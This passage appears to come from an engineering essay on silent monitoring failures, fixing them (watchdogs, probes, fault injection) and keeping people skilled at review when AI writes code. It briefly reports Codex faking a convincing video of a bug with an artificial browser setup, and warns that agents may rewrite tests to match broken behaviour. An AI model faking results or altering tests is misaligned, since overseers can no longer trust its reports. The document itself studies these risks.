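In the follow-up, Wu tried to automate part of the review. Every morning a program scans recent messages for five kinds of warning sign, such as error codes inside an article or a filler sentence repeated three times. If it finds one, it sends the message to a language model, which judges whether the content is false. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that isn't in the message.

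Tested alone, the scanning rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four good messages. But they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure, including an invented conference acceptance. These rates are very uncertain with so few cases, but the pattern is expected, because the rules came from past incidents and the wording of an invented acceptance doesn't distinguish it from a real one.

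The language model might do better, but the tests don't show whether it would. It normally sees a message only after a rule has flagged it, which keeps the cost at zero on quiet days. But a new kind of failure that triggers no rule never reaches the model, so the model can't make up for the rules' main weakness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a similar limit for AI agents that use tools. Its monitors help agents recover when a tool's result breaks a written expectation, but detecting failures that no expectation covers remains an open problem.

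Wu set the conditions for switching on the monitor's alerts before looking at the trial data, and promised to publish a negative result. The monitor flagged nothing during the 12-day live trial. Wu calls its accuracy undefined, even though it made no false accusations, because there may have been nothing to flag or the monitor may have been unable to detect what was there. It had still flagged nothing by early October, after another 56 daily runs. In August, Wu noticed by eye that a nightly report contained an invented credibility label for one source and too high a rating for another. None of the five rules covered this, so Wu added a sixth the same day.

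The monitor also had ten silent failures before the trial ended. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs and logged success. Once it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete article, then reported that the article broke off mid-word. Its switch for live alerts was not connected, and after Wu fixed that, its findings still arrived too late to change the scores as intended. Wu and Claude found these problems mostly by reading the code and questioning the monitor's reports, and its normal operation exposed none of them.

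The case for using a language model as a monitor is still unproven here. The ordinary rules can take over the dull work of checking for known failures, and Wu has kept the weekly review to look for new ones. A stronger model that read every message might catch more, but it would cost more, and someone would still have to test whether it could fail silently.

### What the study can show about trust

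Wu did not measure how much the operator trusted the checks. Wu used the phrase "false confidence" in the April posts, but only after finding the faults, when any earlier confidence was bound to look misplaced. Wu also did not compare the system with a similar one built without AI, so the study can't show that Claude's involvement made silent failures more common.

There is no record of how often Wu was checking, so the long silences are not evidence of complacency. Wu spent weeks on the backup fault and set aside time every week to look for problems, which suggests the opposite. The incidents show that even a careful operator can miss failures for weeks when the monitoring looks the same whether or not the system is working.

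Wu and Claude built the system, investigated and classified its failures, and wrote the paper, with Claude drafting the follow-up under Wu's supervision. This could bias the account toward excusing their own mistakes, or toward dramatic failures that make the lessons more striking. Outsiders can check the counts and dates against the incident reports and code Wu has published, but they can't check what Wu believed at the time.

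The episode closest to automation bias happened in August, after the main study. Wu noticed that the nightly analysis took nearly all its citations from a single month, because the program read only one end of a growing archive. The fix came with 22 passing tests, but it only moved the problem to the other end of the archive, so all the citations now came from August. Wu and Claude explained this as expected behaviour until Wu looked at the report again and realised it was the same fault.

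This time they could see the contrary evidence, and they explained it away. They may have done so because they trusted the passing tests, but people are also reluctant to doubt a repair they have just made. Claude had helped make this one, so it was a poor source of a second opinion. It would be easier to tell these explanations apart if Wu had written down, before each review, what the output should look like and how much the passing tests had influenced that expectation.

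## Building monitors whose own failure is visible

Most of the monitors in Wu's system looked the same whether they were working or had failed. Reliability engineers have several ways to make a failed monitor look different from a working one, though each exposes only some failures.

### Faults that users notice first

In a gray failure, a component partly fails, and its users have trouble while its monitors report that it is healthy. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server with one faulty processor core. The server answers pings and passes its health check, but programs that depend on it get very slow responses.

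*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of machines. A brief network problem and a software defect left a whole group almost frozen, so clients could not write data. The failure detector did not detect the failure because the lead machine kept exchanging heartbeats with the others throughout.

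Other programs had plenty of evidence of the problem. A database's requests timed out and piled up, and machines that asked the leader for a copy of its data got errors. But their code handled these errors without reporting them. One handler logged a warning and closed the connection, which was reasonable for that program but alerted nobody to the leader's state. Huang and colleagues think programmers write such code partly because, by convention, each component should hide its workings and manage its own recovery.

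Huang and colleagues' tool, Panorama, collects this evidence by finding the places in the source code where one component calls another and inserting lines that report whether each call succeeded. Programs that use the same component share their reports, and a simple rule uses the recent ones to judge whether the component is healthy. The researchers reproduced 15 real gray failures, and Panorama detected each in under seven seconds. The existing detectors they tried caught only one within five minutes. The researchers chose the failures themselves, but the gap is large. Panorama slowed the systems by less than 3%.

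*The Ghost in the Datacenter* argues that no failure detector can solve the problem, because parts of a system have different information and cannot synchronise it within a guaranteed time. Panorama has the same limit, but its results suggest that sharing reports is often fast enough.

Panorama depends on other programs making calls, so a broken warehouse link would go unreported on a night with no orders. A queue can also hide a failure by accepting requests for a component that is down, so that every call appears to succeed. Huang and colleagues had to adapt Panorama to recognise queues like this.

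### How much silence is worth

Suppose a service is down 1% of the time and its monitor never raises a false alarm. If *m* is the chance that the monitor stays silent during a fault, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent monitor is hiding one:

0.01*m* / (0.01*m* + 0.99).

If there is a 1% chance of a fault, a working monitor that misses 1% of faults leaves a 0.01% chance of an undetected fault. If the monitor is down 20% of the time, it misses 20.8% of faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), and the chance of an undetected fault rises to about 0.21%, which is 21 times as high. A monitor that caught every fault while running, but was down just as often, would only reduce this to 0.20%, so the team would do better to find out sooner when the monitor is down.

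If a monitor fails about once a year, and someone tests it every *T* days and repairs it if necessary, it will have been down for *T*/2 days on average when a test finds the failure. It is therefore down about *T*/730 of the time.

| Test interval | Monitor dead | Chance of a fault despite silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12% | 0.13% |
| 7 days | 1% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Weekly tests remove most of the risk that quarterly tests leave. Daily tests add little, because by then most of the remaining risk comes from faults that a working monitor misses. (The formula slightly overstates long intervals, since a dead monitor can't die again. The exact figure for 90 days is 11%.)

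These figures are all invented, and they assume that the monitor dies at random times. A monitor that runs on the server it watches may die because the server does. If half of all faults also kill the monitor, and nothing else does, the monitor is dead only 0.5% of the time. But when it is silent, the chance of a fault is 0.51%, which is higher than for the monitor that was dead 20% of the time at random.

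### An alarm that sounds when a signal stops

A dead man's switch raises an alarm when an expected signal stops. The name comes from a control that stops a train if the driver lets go of it. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, training material for the monitoring program Prometheus, shows how to use one to test the alarm system itself:

1. The team writes an alert rule that is always true.
2. Every few minutes, the alarm system sends the resulting alert to an outside service.
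3. If an alert doesn't arrive on time, with some allowance for delay, the outside service notifies the team.

This exposes a broken alarm system even if the whole company has lost its internet connection. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists wrong settings, bad credentials and firewalls among the usual causes of alarm failure.

However, the rule is true whatever happens to the warehouse link, so the alert would have kept arriving while the shop's dashboard wrongly showed "connected". The alert is also sent by a different route from urgent pages, so a wrong phone number for those pages could go unnoticed. Stapelberg (2015) describes a setup that tests delivery too. The alarm system emails a test alert every day, and a script in the recipient's Gmail account checks that the last two arrived.

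A dead man's switch is useful only if someone is notified when the signal stops. *Always Firing Alerts*, part of Yellowbrick's product documentation, describes the same kind of permanent alert, but the product discards it to prevent "unnecessary noise". An engineer who checked might notice that the alert had stopped, but she would not be notified.

For scheduled jobs, Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends paging someone when a job has not succeeded recently enough, which covers jobs that failed, hung or never started. The guide suggests allowing time for at least two full runs, such as ten hours for a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour.

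In January 2017, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab accidentally deleted data from its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) recounts that engineers looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. The scheduler emailed a notice of each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. An alarm triggered by a missing backup would not have relied on those emails. GitLab restored the site from a copy about six hours old, which existed only because an engineer had made it for another purpose that afternoon.

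The rejected emails were also GitLab's only way of reporting a failed backup. After the outage in which three alarms failed, Wu (2026) adopted a rule that an alert must not depend on the component whose failure it reports. *When Errors Become Narratives* gives the example of reporting a gateway failure through a channel that still works when the gateway is down.

A shared dependency is easy to overlook. Wu later noted that the monitor for false content and the watchdog over it ran on the same computer, so both stopped whenever that computer did. GitLab's public monitoring page could not handle the number of visitors during the outage. A separate route for alerts also can't help if the monitor never sends one, as with the shop's dashboard.

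### Acting as a customer

The engineer's morning test order was an end-to-end probe, a test that uses a service as a customer would. A program can place such an order every few minutes. Google notes that only such tests can detect when a service returns the wrong content with a success code. They also work on quiet nights, when there are no real orders to fail.

The probe has to follow the order all the way to the warehouse, because if the shop queues orders, its confirmation page will look normal even when the link to the warehouse is down. The equivalent test for a backup is to restore it and check the data, which GitLab now does daily for its main databases.

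A probe shows only what happens to one artificial customer. At sketch.dev, a probe that logged in as an ordinary user would have worked normally until the endless loop overloaded the servers. Probes also miss failures that retries hide, and they give no warning that a disk is about to fill up. Google uses measurements from inside its systems to detect these problems. Programmers often make systems handle test orders differently so that nobody packs and ships them. A test order may therefore succeed at a step where real orders fail.

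### A third state, and a second list

A monitor with only two states has to show one of them even when it has failed to measure anything, as the shop's monitor did when it showed "connected". A separate "unknown" state avoids this if people treat it as a problem. Parris tells reviewers that an "unknown" result from the AIRA scanner doesn't mean the code is safe, and that in critical code it should count as a failure until someone has checked.

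Readings should also become "unknown" when they are too old or when the monitor doesn't recognise them. Wu's monitor for false content checked for three words that meant a job had failed, and ignored any others. The jobs used other words for failure too, including one for output they could not parse. If every job had failed to parse its output on the same day, Wu reports, the monitor would have recorded no serious problems while a separate watchdog was raising alerts. Wu added a test that the monitor's list of words matches the jobs' list. Treating unfamiliar words as "unknown" would also have worked, and would cover words missing from both lists.

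If a monitor reads "connected" because it is testing the wrong thing, an "unknown" state won't expose the error. An "unknown" state also helps only if it reaches someone. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty marked its data invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read the marker.

Comparing declared with actual state catches failures in which each part works but the team is not running what it thinks it is. One finished job had never run because nobody had scheduled it, so Wu wrote a program that compares the list of intended jobs with the scheduler's own list. A tool for updating the scheduler had helped hide the omission. It never checked whether a new list had been installed, so it could report success even after the scheduler rejected one.

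Google's *Monitoring* recommends recording the version, start-up options and configuration of each running program, mainly so that engineers can connect an outage with a recent change. At the shop, comparing this record with the team's own list could reveal that the monitor was still pinging an old warehouse server, unless the list also gave the old address.

Wu at first let the comparison program correct the differences it found. A bug then made the program create a duplicate entry in the scheduler, which came back three times. Wu's rule now is that programs that check the system must not change it.

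### Causing the failure on purpose

An alert rule may not fire for months or years after someone writes it, so Google recommends testing it in three stages. Engineers check that the program's measurements change when something goes wrong, that the rule turns those measurements into an alert, and that the alert goes to the right place. When Google wrote this advice, no tool for such tests was widely used. Packt's *Unit-testing alerting rules* explains how promtool now tests the second stage for Prometheus by feeding invented measurements to a rule.

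A rule can pass that test even if the live program has stopped producing the measurement. Fault injection can cover all three stages at once. The engineer blocks the real warehouse link at a quiet time and waits for her phone to ring.

Fault injection only tests the failures someone thinks of. Wu tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The defences handled all 16 only after Wu added new defences for weaknesses the tests exposed. Fault injection can also add false entries to real records. For about two months, automated tests of Wu's monitor for false content wrote invented failures into the monitor's live history around three times a day.

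Engineers can also test a check by deliberately breaking the rule it enforces. If a check is supposed to fail when the assistant has more than 12 tools, an engineer gives the assistant 13, confirms that the check fails, and removes the extra tool. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way. Wu also found checks that searched the code for a required phrase and always passed because they found the phrase in their own text.

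In the follow-up study, Wu also did the reverse, turning off one detection rule at a time and confirming that a known bad message then got through. This shows that catching the message depends on that rule. Neither method reveals a problem that no check covers. Wu's rules all passed, even though they had missed every new kind of failure.

### The connection monitor, repaired

Here is the shop's monitor with its faults corrected.

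```python
import time

def monitor(connection, dashboard, log):
    while True:
        try:
            connection.ping(timeout=2)  # error if no reply in 2 seconds
            status = "connected"
            log.info("reply received")
        except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError) as err:
            status = "disconnected"
            log.warning("no reply: %r", err)
        dashboard.show(status, expires_after=30)
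        time.sleep(5)
```

| Original | Repaired | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `status = "connected"` before the loop | Removed | The program can't show "connected" until it has had a reply |
| No record of replies | `log.info("reply received")` | The log shows when the last reply came |
| `except Exception:` | `except (ConnectionError, TimeoutError) as err:` | An unexpected error, such as a misspelt `ping`, stops the program |
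| `pass` | `status = "disconnected"` and a log message | A lost link changes the display and leaves a record |
| `dashboard.show(status)` | `dashboard.show(status, expires_after=30)` | If the monitor stops or hangs, the display changes to "unknown" after 30 seconds |

The expiry has to run in the dashboard's own program, because a hung monitor can't update anything. The alert rule now pages the engineer when the dashboard has shown something other than "connected" for a full minute.

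The monitor still only tests whether the warehouse's server answers a ping. Every five minutes, a scheduler starts a second program that tests whether orders arrive.

```python
def check_orders(shop, warehouse, switch):
    order = shop.place_test_order()
    if warehouse.has_received(order, wait=60):
        switch.check_in()   # an outside service pages after 15 minutes without this
```

The program reaches its last line, which signals the outside service, only if the warehouse has the order. The service receives no signal and pages the engineer if the order gets lost, the program crashes, or the scheduler never starts the program.

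When the link drops at 14:10, the engineer gets a page at about 14:11. If that page fails to reach her, the outside service sends its own between 14:20 and 14:25. Either page comes before the warehouse manager's call at 14:30.

The second program could have a silent fault too. If `has_received` returned a written report instead of yes or no, Python would treat any report as a yes, even one that read "not found", and the program would check in every time. The team could expose this fault by blocking the link on purpose, because no page would come. The team still needs a permanent test alert, because if only the ordinary pager route breaks, test orders keep arriving and the outside service sends no alert.

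### Scanners and tests for error handlers

The team could have caught the original `except` clause before it ran by using a static scanner such as AIRA, which can easily flag a handler that catches every error and does nothing. The scanner also checks for programs that start up despite an error and for code whose tests mostly cover success. It would not detect that the dashboard had no expiry time or that a ping could hang, and it can't determine whether `break` or `continue` is right in a particular loop.

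A team might ask a language model to look for bad handlers instead. In one comparison by Parris, the scanner reported 44 findings for every one from a model, but some may have been false alarms. The scanner's clearer advantage is that it returns the same results each time it checks the same code, so a team can use it to block changes automatically and see which rule a change broke.

Testing failure paths can find faults that have no recognisable pattern. A test could give the repaired monitor a fake connection that raises `TimeoutError`, then check that the dashboard shows "disconnected".

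If one AI system writes both the monitor and this test, the two may share a mistake. For example, the connection library might raise its own `PingTimeout` error, unrelated to Python's `TimeoutError`. If the handler and the test both use `TimeoutError`, the test passes, but the live monitor crashes the first time a reply is late. The expiry limits the damage by changing the display to "unknown".

Wu's false-content monitor had scanned disabled jobs for five days for a similar reason. It looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept the file somewhere else. The tests passed because they put the file where the monitor looked.

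More tests from the AI may only repeat its assumption about how a component fails. It is safer to have the real component produce the error, for example by running the real library against a switched-off server. The test then depends on what the library does rather than on what the test's author believed it would do.

### False alarms and missed faults

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but usually raises more false alarms, and people stop responding when they get too many. Google reports that the team running Bigtable, one of its databases, got so many email alerts and pages that it spent much of its time looking for the few that mattered and often missed problems that affected users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults. Ewaschuk, whose notes on alerting at Google influenced the Prometheus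 guide, considers too much monitoring a harder problem than too little.

The objection is serious, though it rests on engineering teams' experience rather than an experiment. An ignored page does no more good than one that was never sent. If false alarms lead an engineer to ignore one real page in five, her team is about as badly off as if the monitor were down 20% of the time.

A team can sometimes avoid most false alarms by accepting a short delay. The shop's monitor sends about 17,000 pings a day. If one reply in 1,000 gets lost by chance, paging on every lost reply would produce 17 false alarms a day. Waiting for three lost replies in a row would cut that to one in more than 150 years, and would delay a page about a real failure by about 14 seconds. Real network trouble comes in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests. The repaired monitor therefore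 waits a full minute.

The choice is harder when a measurement gets worse gradually. Huang and colleagues mention an AWS outage that began with a memory leak, in which a program slowly used up its machine's memory. AWS monitored memory use, but normal use varied so much that it was hard to set a suitable limit, and the monitor raised no alarm.

A team can test a new alert by recording when it would have fired without paging anyone. Wu did this with the monitor for false content. On its first live run, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text flagged star ratings, which appeared in about ten sources and would have triggered it every day. Wu changed the rule that day, and it raised no more false alarms in the 26-day trial. After a quiet trial, the team still has to cause a fault and check that the alert fires.

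### When failing loudly does more harm

Making failures visible can also take a service down. Suppose an online shop has ten web servers, and each reports itself unhealthy if it can't reach the database. When the database stops for a minute, all ten report a failure at once. AWS and other cloud companies can automatically replace servers that fail their health checks, so a system that does this might remove all ten. Customers would then lose even the pages that don't need the database.

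According to a summary by Lumigo, a monitoring company, some of Amazon's systems "fail open", so if every server reports a failure, they keep sending traffic to all of them. Amazon uses this approach cautiously, because a failure of every server can look the same as a false alarm caused by something they share. Where no such safeguard exists, Amazon advises letting automatic systems act only on checks of the server itself. A separate monitor checks the database and other shared systems, with limits that stop the automation from taking drastic action and bring in a person.

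A failure can be obvious to engineers without stopping the service for customers. An online shop can show yesterday's prices while its price service is down, as long as the fallback also raises an alert. It can accept orders into a queue that survives a restart while the warehouse link is down. But if the shop can't store an order at all, it should reject the order with an error message, because a false confirmation would be worse for the customer.

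### Checks that need checking

Every extra check is more code that can fail, even a check meant to prevent silent failures. Wu once wrote a shared helper to retry failed operations, but the way it reported errors made about 20 scripts stop partway through without warning. Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one and reports that incidents became less frequent afterward, though other changes may explain the decline.

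Google suggests that teams consider removing any alert configuration they use less than once a quarter. This could remove the alerts that guard against rare silent failures. Testing an alert regularly counts as using it, so a sensible version of the rule would be to delete an alert only if nobody thinks it is worth testing.

Testing an existing monitor can reduce risk more than adding another. In the earlier calculation, a monitor that was not working 20% of the time left a 0.21% chance that a fault was present when no alert had fired. Adding an identical monitor would cut this to 0.04% if the two failed independently, while testing the first one every week would cut it to 0.02%.

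## Keeping people able to find failures

The shop's two repaired programs catch a broken link and a lost order. They won't catch a failure that nobody on the team imagined, such as orders that arrive with the wrong delivery address. Someone has to look for such failures and know the system well enough to recognise them. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people looking, mostly on students in simulators. The evidence about people's knowledge of the system is newer and includes a trial with working programmers.

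### Practising with an aid that fails

Teaching students about omission errors did not reduce those errors in Skitka's crew experiment. Letting people experience such an error seems to work better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told those students how well they had detected the faults.

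In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| | Only warned | Met failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14 | 19 |

The percentages in the first row are consistent with 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percentage points.

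The gap had almost closed by the second unannounced fault, so the warned group learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The training therefore prevented roughly one missed fault per person. That would matter little on a system that fails every day, but on-call engineers rarely face silent failures. If the shop has one silent failure every 200 days and six engineers take turns on call, each will face one about every three years.

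The lesson also did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory with the opposite result. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to become wary only of the function they have seen fail and to go on trusting the others.

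Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. Half got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everyone got one at the end. Of the 44 who had seen the early one, 2 followed the last wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the groups that worked for two hours, the early failure made people check more thoroughly throughout, although the difference was small (97% of the necessary readings against 92%).

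Five of the 11 people who followed the bad advice had opened every reading they needed to refute it, and four of those five had apparently not taken the readings in, so more checking would not have prevented every mistake.

Both experiments tested people within hours of the failure that was meant to teach them, so the results don't show whether an engineer would still be checking more carefully a month later.

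### Manual turns, divided attention and first guesses

In the flight simulator, a ten-minute return to manual work helped people catch more failures afterwards. A software team could imitate this by handling one minor incident a month without AI, but it would have to make sure that people complied. In two pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% and then about 25% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway.

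Training people to divide their attention better may not be enough. In Bagheri and Jamieson's study, participants with the reliable program still caught fewer failures than the others, even once they were dividing their attention about as well.

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they accept advice. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such features can reduce overreliance on AI. The experiment studied decisions made with AI advice, not programming.

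### Drills, planted defects and written predictions

An engineering team can turn these findings into routines, though the routines themselves seem to be untested on engineers.

Teams can run incident drills with a monitor disabled. Ordinary fault injection tests the alert, but this drill disables the alert too, to see whether the engineer notices the fault without it. At the shop, a colleague could cut the link to a practice copy of the warehouse and freeze that copy's dashboard on "connected". The engineer would know that one of her monitors will fail that week, but not which one. Afterwards, they would review what she missed and where she could have seen it. Training with silent failures did not protect people against wrong diagnoses, so another drill should give her an AI summary that blames the wrong component. The colleague has to keep watching the real system throughout, in case it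 fails during the exercise.

A second routine is to plant defects in code review. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners more threats to find than real luggage would, and it gives managers a detection rate. That rate is weaker evidence of how well screeners detect real weapons, because nobody knows how many of those get through, and screeners may learn to recognise the false images.

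Reviewers also get too little practice. The reviewer in the earlier example encountered a silent defect only once every two and a half weeks, and might never learn that she had missed it. Planting one defect a week would more than triple the number she encounters, and she would learn each time whether she had caught it. That feedback seemed to help the programmers in the October 2026 experiment.

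One reviewer's score is only a rough estimate. After 20 planted defects, a measured catch rate of 40% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The choice of defects matters even more, since some in that experiment were far easier to catch than others. A team that plants easy defects will get too high a score. Any team that plants defects also needs an automatic check that prevents them from being merged, because some reviewers will approve them.

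The third routine applies the idea of committing first. Before she opens the agent's code for a connection monitor, the engineer writes down the failures she expects it to handle:

- The link drops.
- The ping never returns.
- The monitor itself stops.
- The server answers, but orders don't arrive.

She then looks for the code that handles each failure on her list. A missing handler is hard to notice in a long change because there is nothing there to read, but with the list she will find an item that has no matching code. The list also helps her decide what to test, which is where the programmers in the October experiment most often failed. She should write it before asking the agent for its own, since the agent may omit the same failure from both its list and its code.

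### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

An engineer can write a useful list only if she knows how the system fails. Shen and Tamkin ran a trial through a fellowship programme at Anthropic to test whether people gain such knowledge while an AI helps them.

Fifty-two programmers did two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They first wrote a timer, then a function that retrieved records and handled errors when a record was missing. Half of the programmers could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

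The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the figure as 17%. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could be from about one point to seven. The measured gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The AI group was not clearly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

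The programmers without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical programmer in that group hit three, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors, such as a warning that an operation had never run, forced them to work out how Trio behaves.

People used the assistant in very different ways:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
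|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the last row let the AI write the code, as those in the first row did, but then spent a few more minutes understanding it. Two people are too few to prove much. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to debug may have scored worst because they understood least to begin with. A team could reasonably ask engineers to question an agent about its error handling before they approve it, without expecting scores like these.

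The trial measured skill that people failed to gain in about an hour. It doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skill they already have, which was Bainbridge's concern, or that the gap would last. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the programmers used it through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more because they require less participation, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

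Other research supports this but isn't conclusive. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure what people can do without AI, but only in small groups. Data from AI tools cover many more people but don't show what they could do without help.

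In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, some said they had learned new skills with AI and taken on work that had been beyond them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, argues that skill suffers when AI replaces practice and may grow faster when AI adds to it. So two programmers can produce equally good AI-assisted work and differ widely in skill. A manager who sees only the finished work can't tell which of them is more skilled, but a drill without AI might show the difference.

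### Read the code or test what it does?

Some engineers think a team must read and understand its error handling, while others would rather spend the time testing what the software does.

Error handling is a good case for having people read the code, because it seldom runs and ordinary tests rarely reach it, yet anyone who looks at an `except` clause containing only `pass` can see the problem in seconds. Understanding the code also helps engineers guess where to look during an incident. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that a model's review covers the code that exists and rarely reveals a requirement that nobody wrote down. He wants a person to own every merge because a model can't take responsibility for an outage.

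Reviewers cannot read all the code, and they miss subtle faults in what they do read. Programmers in the October experiment fixed fewer than half of the silent defects, even in single short functions. Osmani accepts that nobody can read every line any more. He recommends matching review to the harm a mistake could do, with a glance for a settings change, and tests, two different AI reviewers and a person who knows the system well for a payment system. The weak point is judging that harm before the review, since the change that brought down sketch.dev looked like harmless moved code.

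AI reviewers can't simply take over reading the code. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani sees this as a reason to use more than one reviewer, but so little overlap also means that either many of the findings were false alarms or each reviewer missed many real faults.

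*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by the programmer Dan Luu (2026), makes the best case for testing. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small processor design company that did not review code by default. About 20 designers and 20 test engineers ran tests day and night on some 1,000 machines. Roughly 80% of the machines generated new tests, and the rest reran old ones, mostly tests that had once found a bug. By Luu's account, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, far fewer than any software company Luu has worked for.

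Centaur relied on random testing, also called fuzzing, in which a program generates inputs and checks that a rule always holds. The room-booking function from the October experiment, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, shows why this can work better than reading the code. If a random tester draws pairs of one-hour classes that can start at any minute within an eight-hour period, about one pair in 270 will be back to back. A run of 10,000 pairs would therefore include about 36 of them, and a computer can test all 10,000 in seconds.

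Testing spares people the work of spotting the fault, but someone still has to specify what the program should do. If the tester's author also believes that back-to-back classes should merge, all 10,000 pairs will pass despite the fault.

Swallowed exceptions make random testing less effective because they prevent crashes, the easiest failures for a random tester to recognise. The shop's original monitor would pass any number of tests with random network faults unless someone had written the rule that the display must not show "connected" while the link is down.

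People often object that processors are unusually easy to test this way, because their designers work from an exact definition of what each instruction does. Few teams have anything like that for their error handling. Luu disagrees, and reports having since used the method successfully on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit. This is one person's experience with no comparison group, and Centaur differed from most companies in other ways. It put about 55% of its effort into testing, by Luu's rough estimate, and made testing a career equal to development. Luu thinks the dedicated testers were probably the biggest difference, and a company that drops code review without hiring them would be copying only the less expensive part of Centaur's approach.

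A team also can't leave testing entirely to AI. Luu finds that the tests models write by default are poor. Random testers written by models often find real bugs within minutes, but they miss basic cases unless a person directs them. In mid-2025 Luu asked Codex which change had introduced a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the feature working before one change and failing after it. Luu suspected a problem, repeated the steps by hand, and found that Codex had faked the result with an artificial browser setup.

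Reading and testing find different faults in error handling. Reading finds handlers that do nothing, and a scanner can list those so that a person reads them first. A test with the real library can expose a handler that names the wrong type of error, which a reader could easily approve.

Osmani recommends mutation testing, which helps to find behavior that the tests don't check. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as `<=` to `<`, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, no test depends on the difference. For the booking function, this could reveal that no test covers back-to-back classes, even if nobody had thought of that case. A person then has to decide which version is right. Osmani also advises reading changes to tests before changes to code, because an agent that breaks something may rewrite the test to match the broken behavior.

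### Someone who can explain the alert

Most developers want the final say. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each would allow. In 74% of the answers, AI could at most do the work and wait for a person to approve it. In another 10%, it could go ahead unless someone stopped it, and in the remaining 16% it needed no approval.

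Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do the work, while those with more demanding tasks were more willing to let it make decisions without approval. Both associations were small. A typical difference between people in accountability or task demands was associated with a change of about a fifth in the odds. The second finding is still a concern because AI has been adding to reviewers' workload. If busier reviewers are more willing to give up approval, they may stop requiring it when they have the most AI decisions to check.

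Developers were also more willing to give AI autonomy over testing, code review and security than over writing code. If a team relies on testing instead of reading the code, it should be more reluctant to hand over that work than the writing.

These answers are about preferences, and a person can insist on approving work without understanding it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of the "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the job title but can't follow what they approve. They describe this as a risk and did not measure how common it is.

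A team can check for it by giving each alert a named owner and asking the owner to explain it without AI. At the shop, the engineer might say that the link alert pages her when the dashboard has shown something other than "connected" for a minute, that it doesn't detect whether orders are arriving, and that it last went off in March, when she blocked the link on purpose. The experiments on accountability suggested that this should help most with alerts that nobody owned before. If the owner can't say what would set an alert off, the team should use that alert in its next drill.
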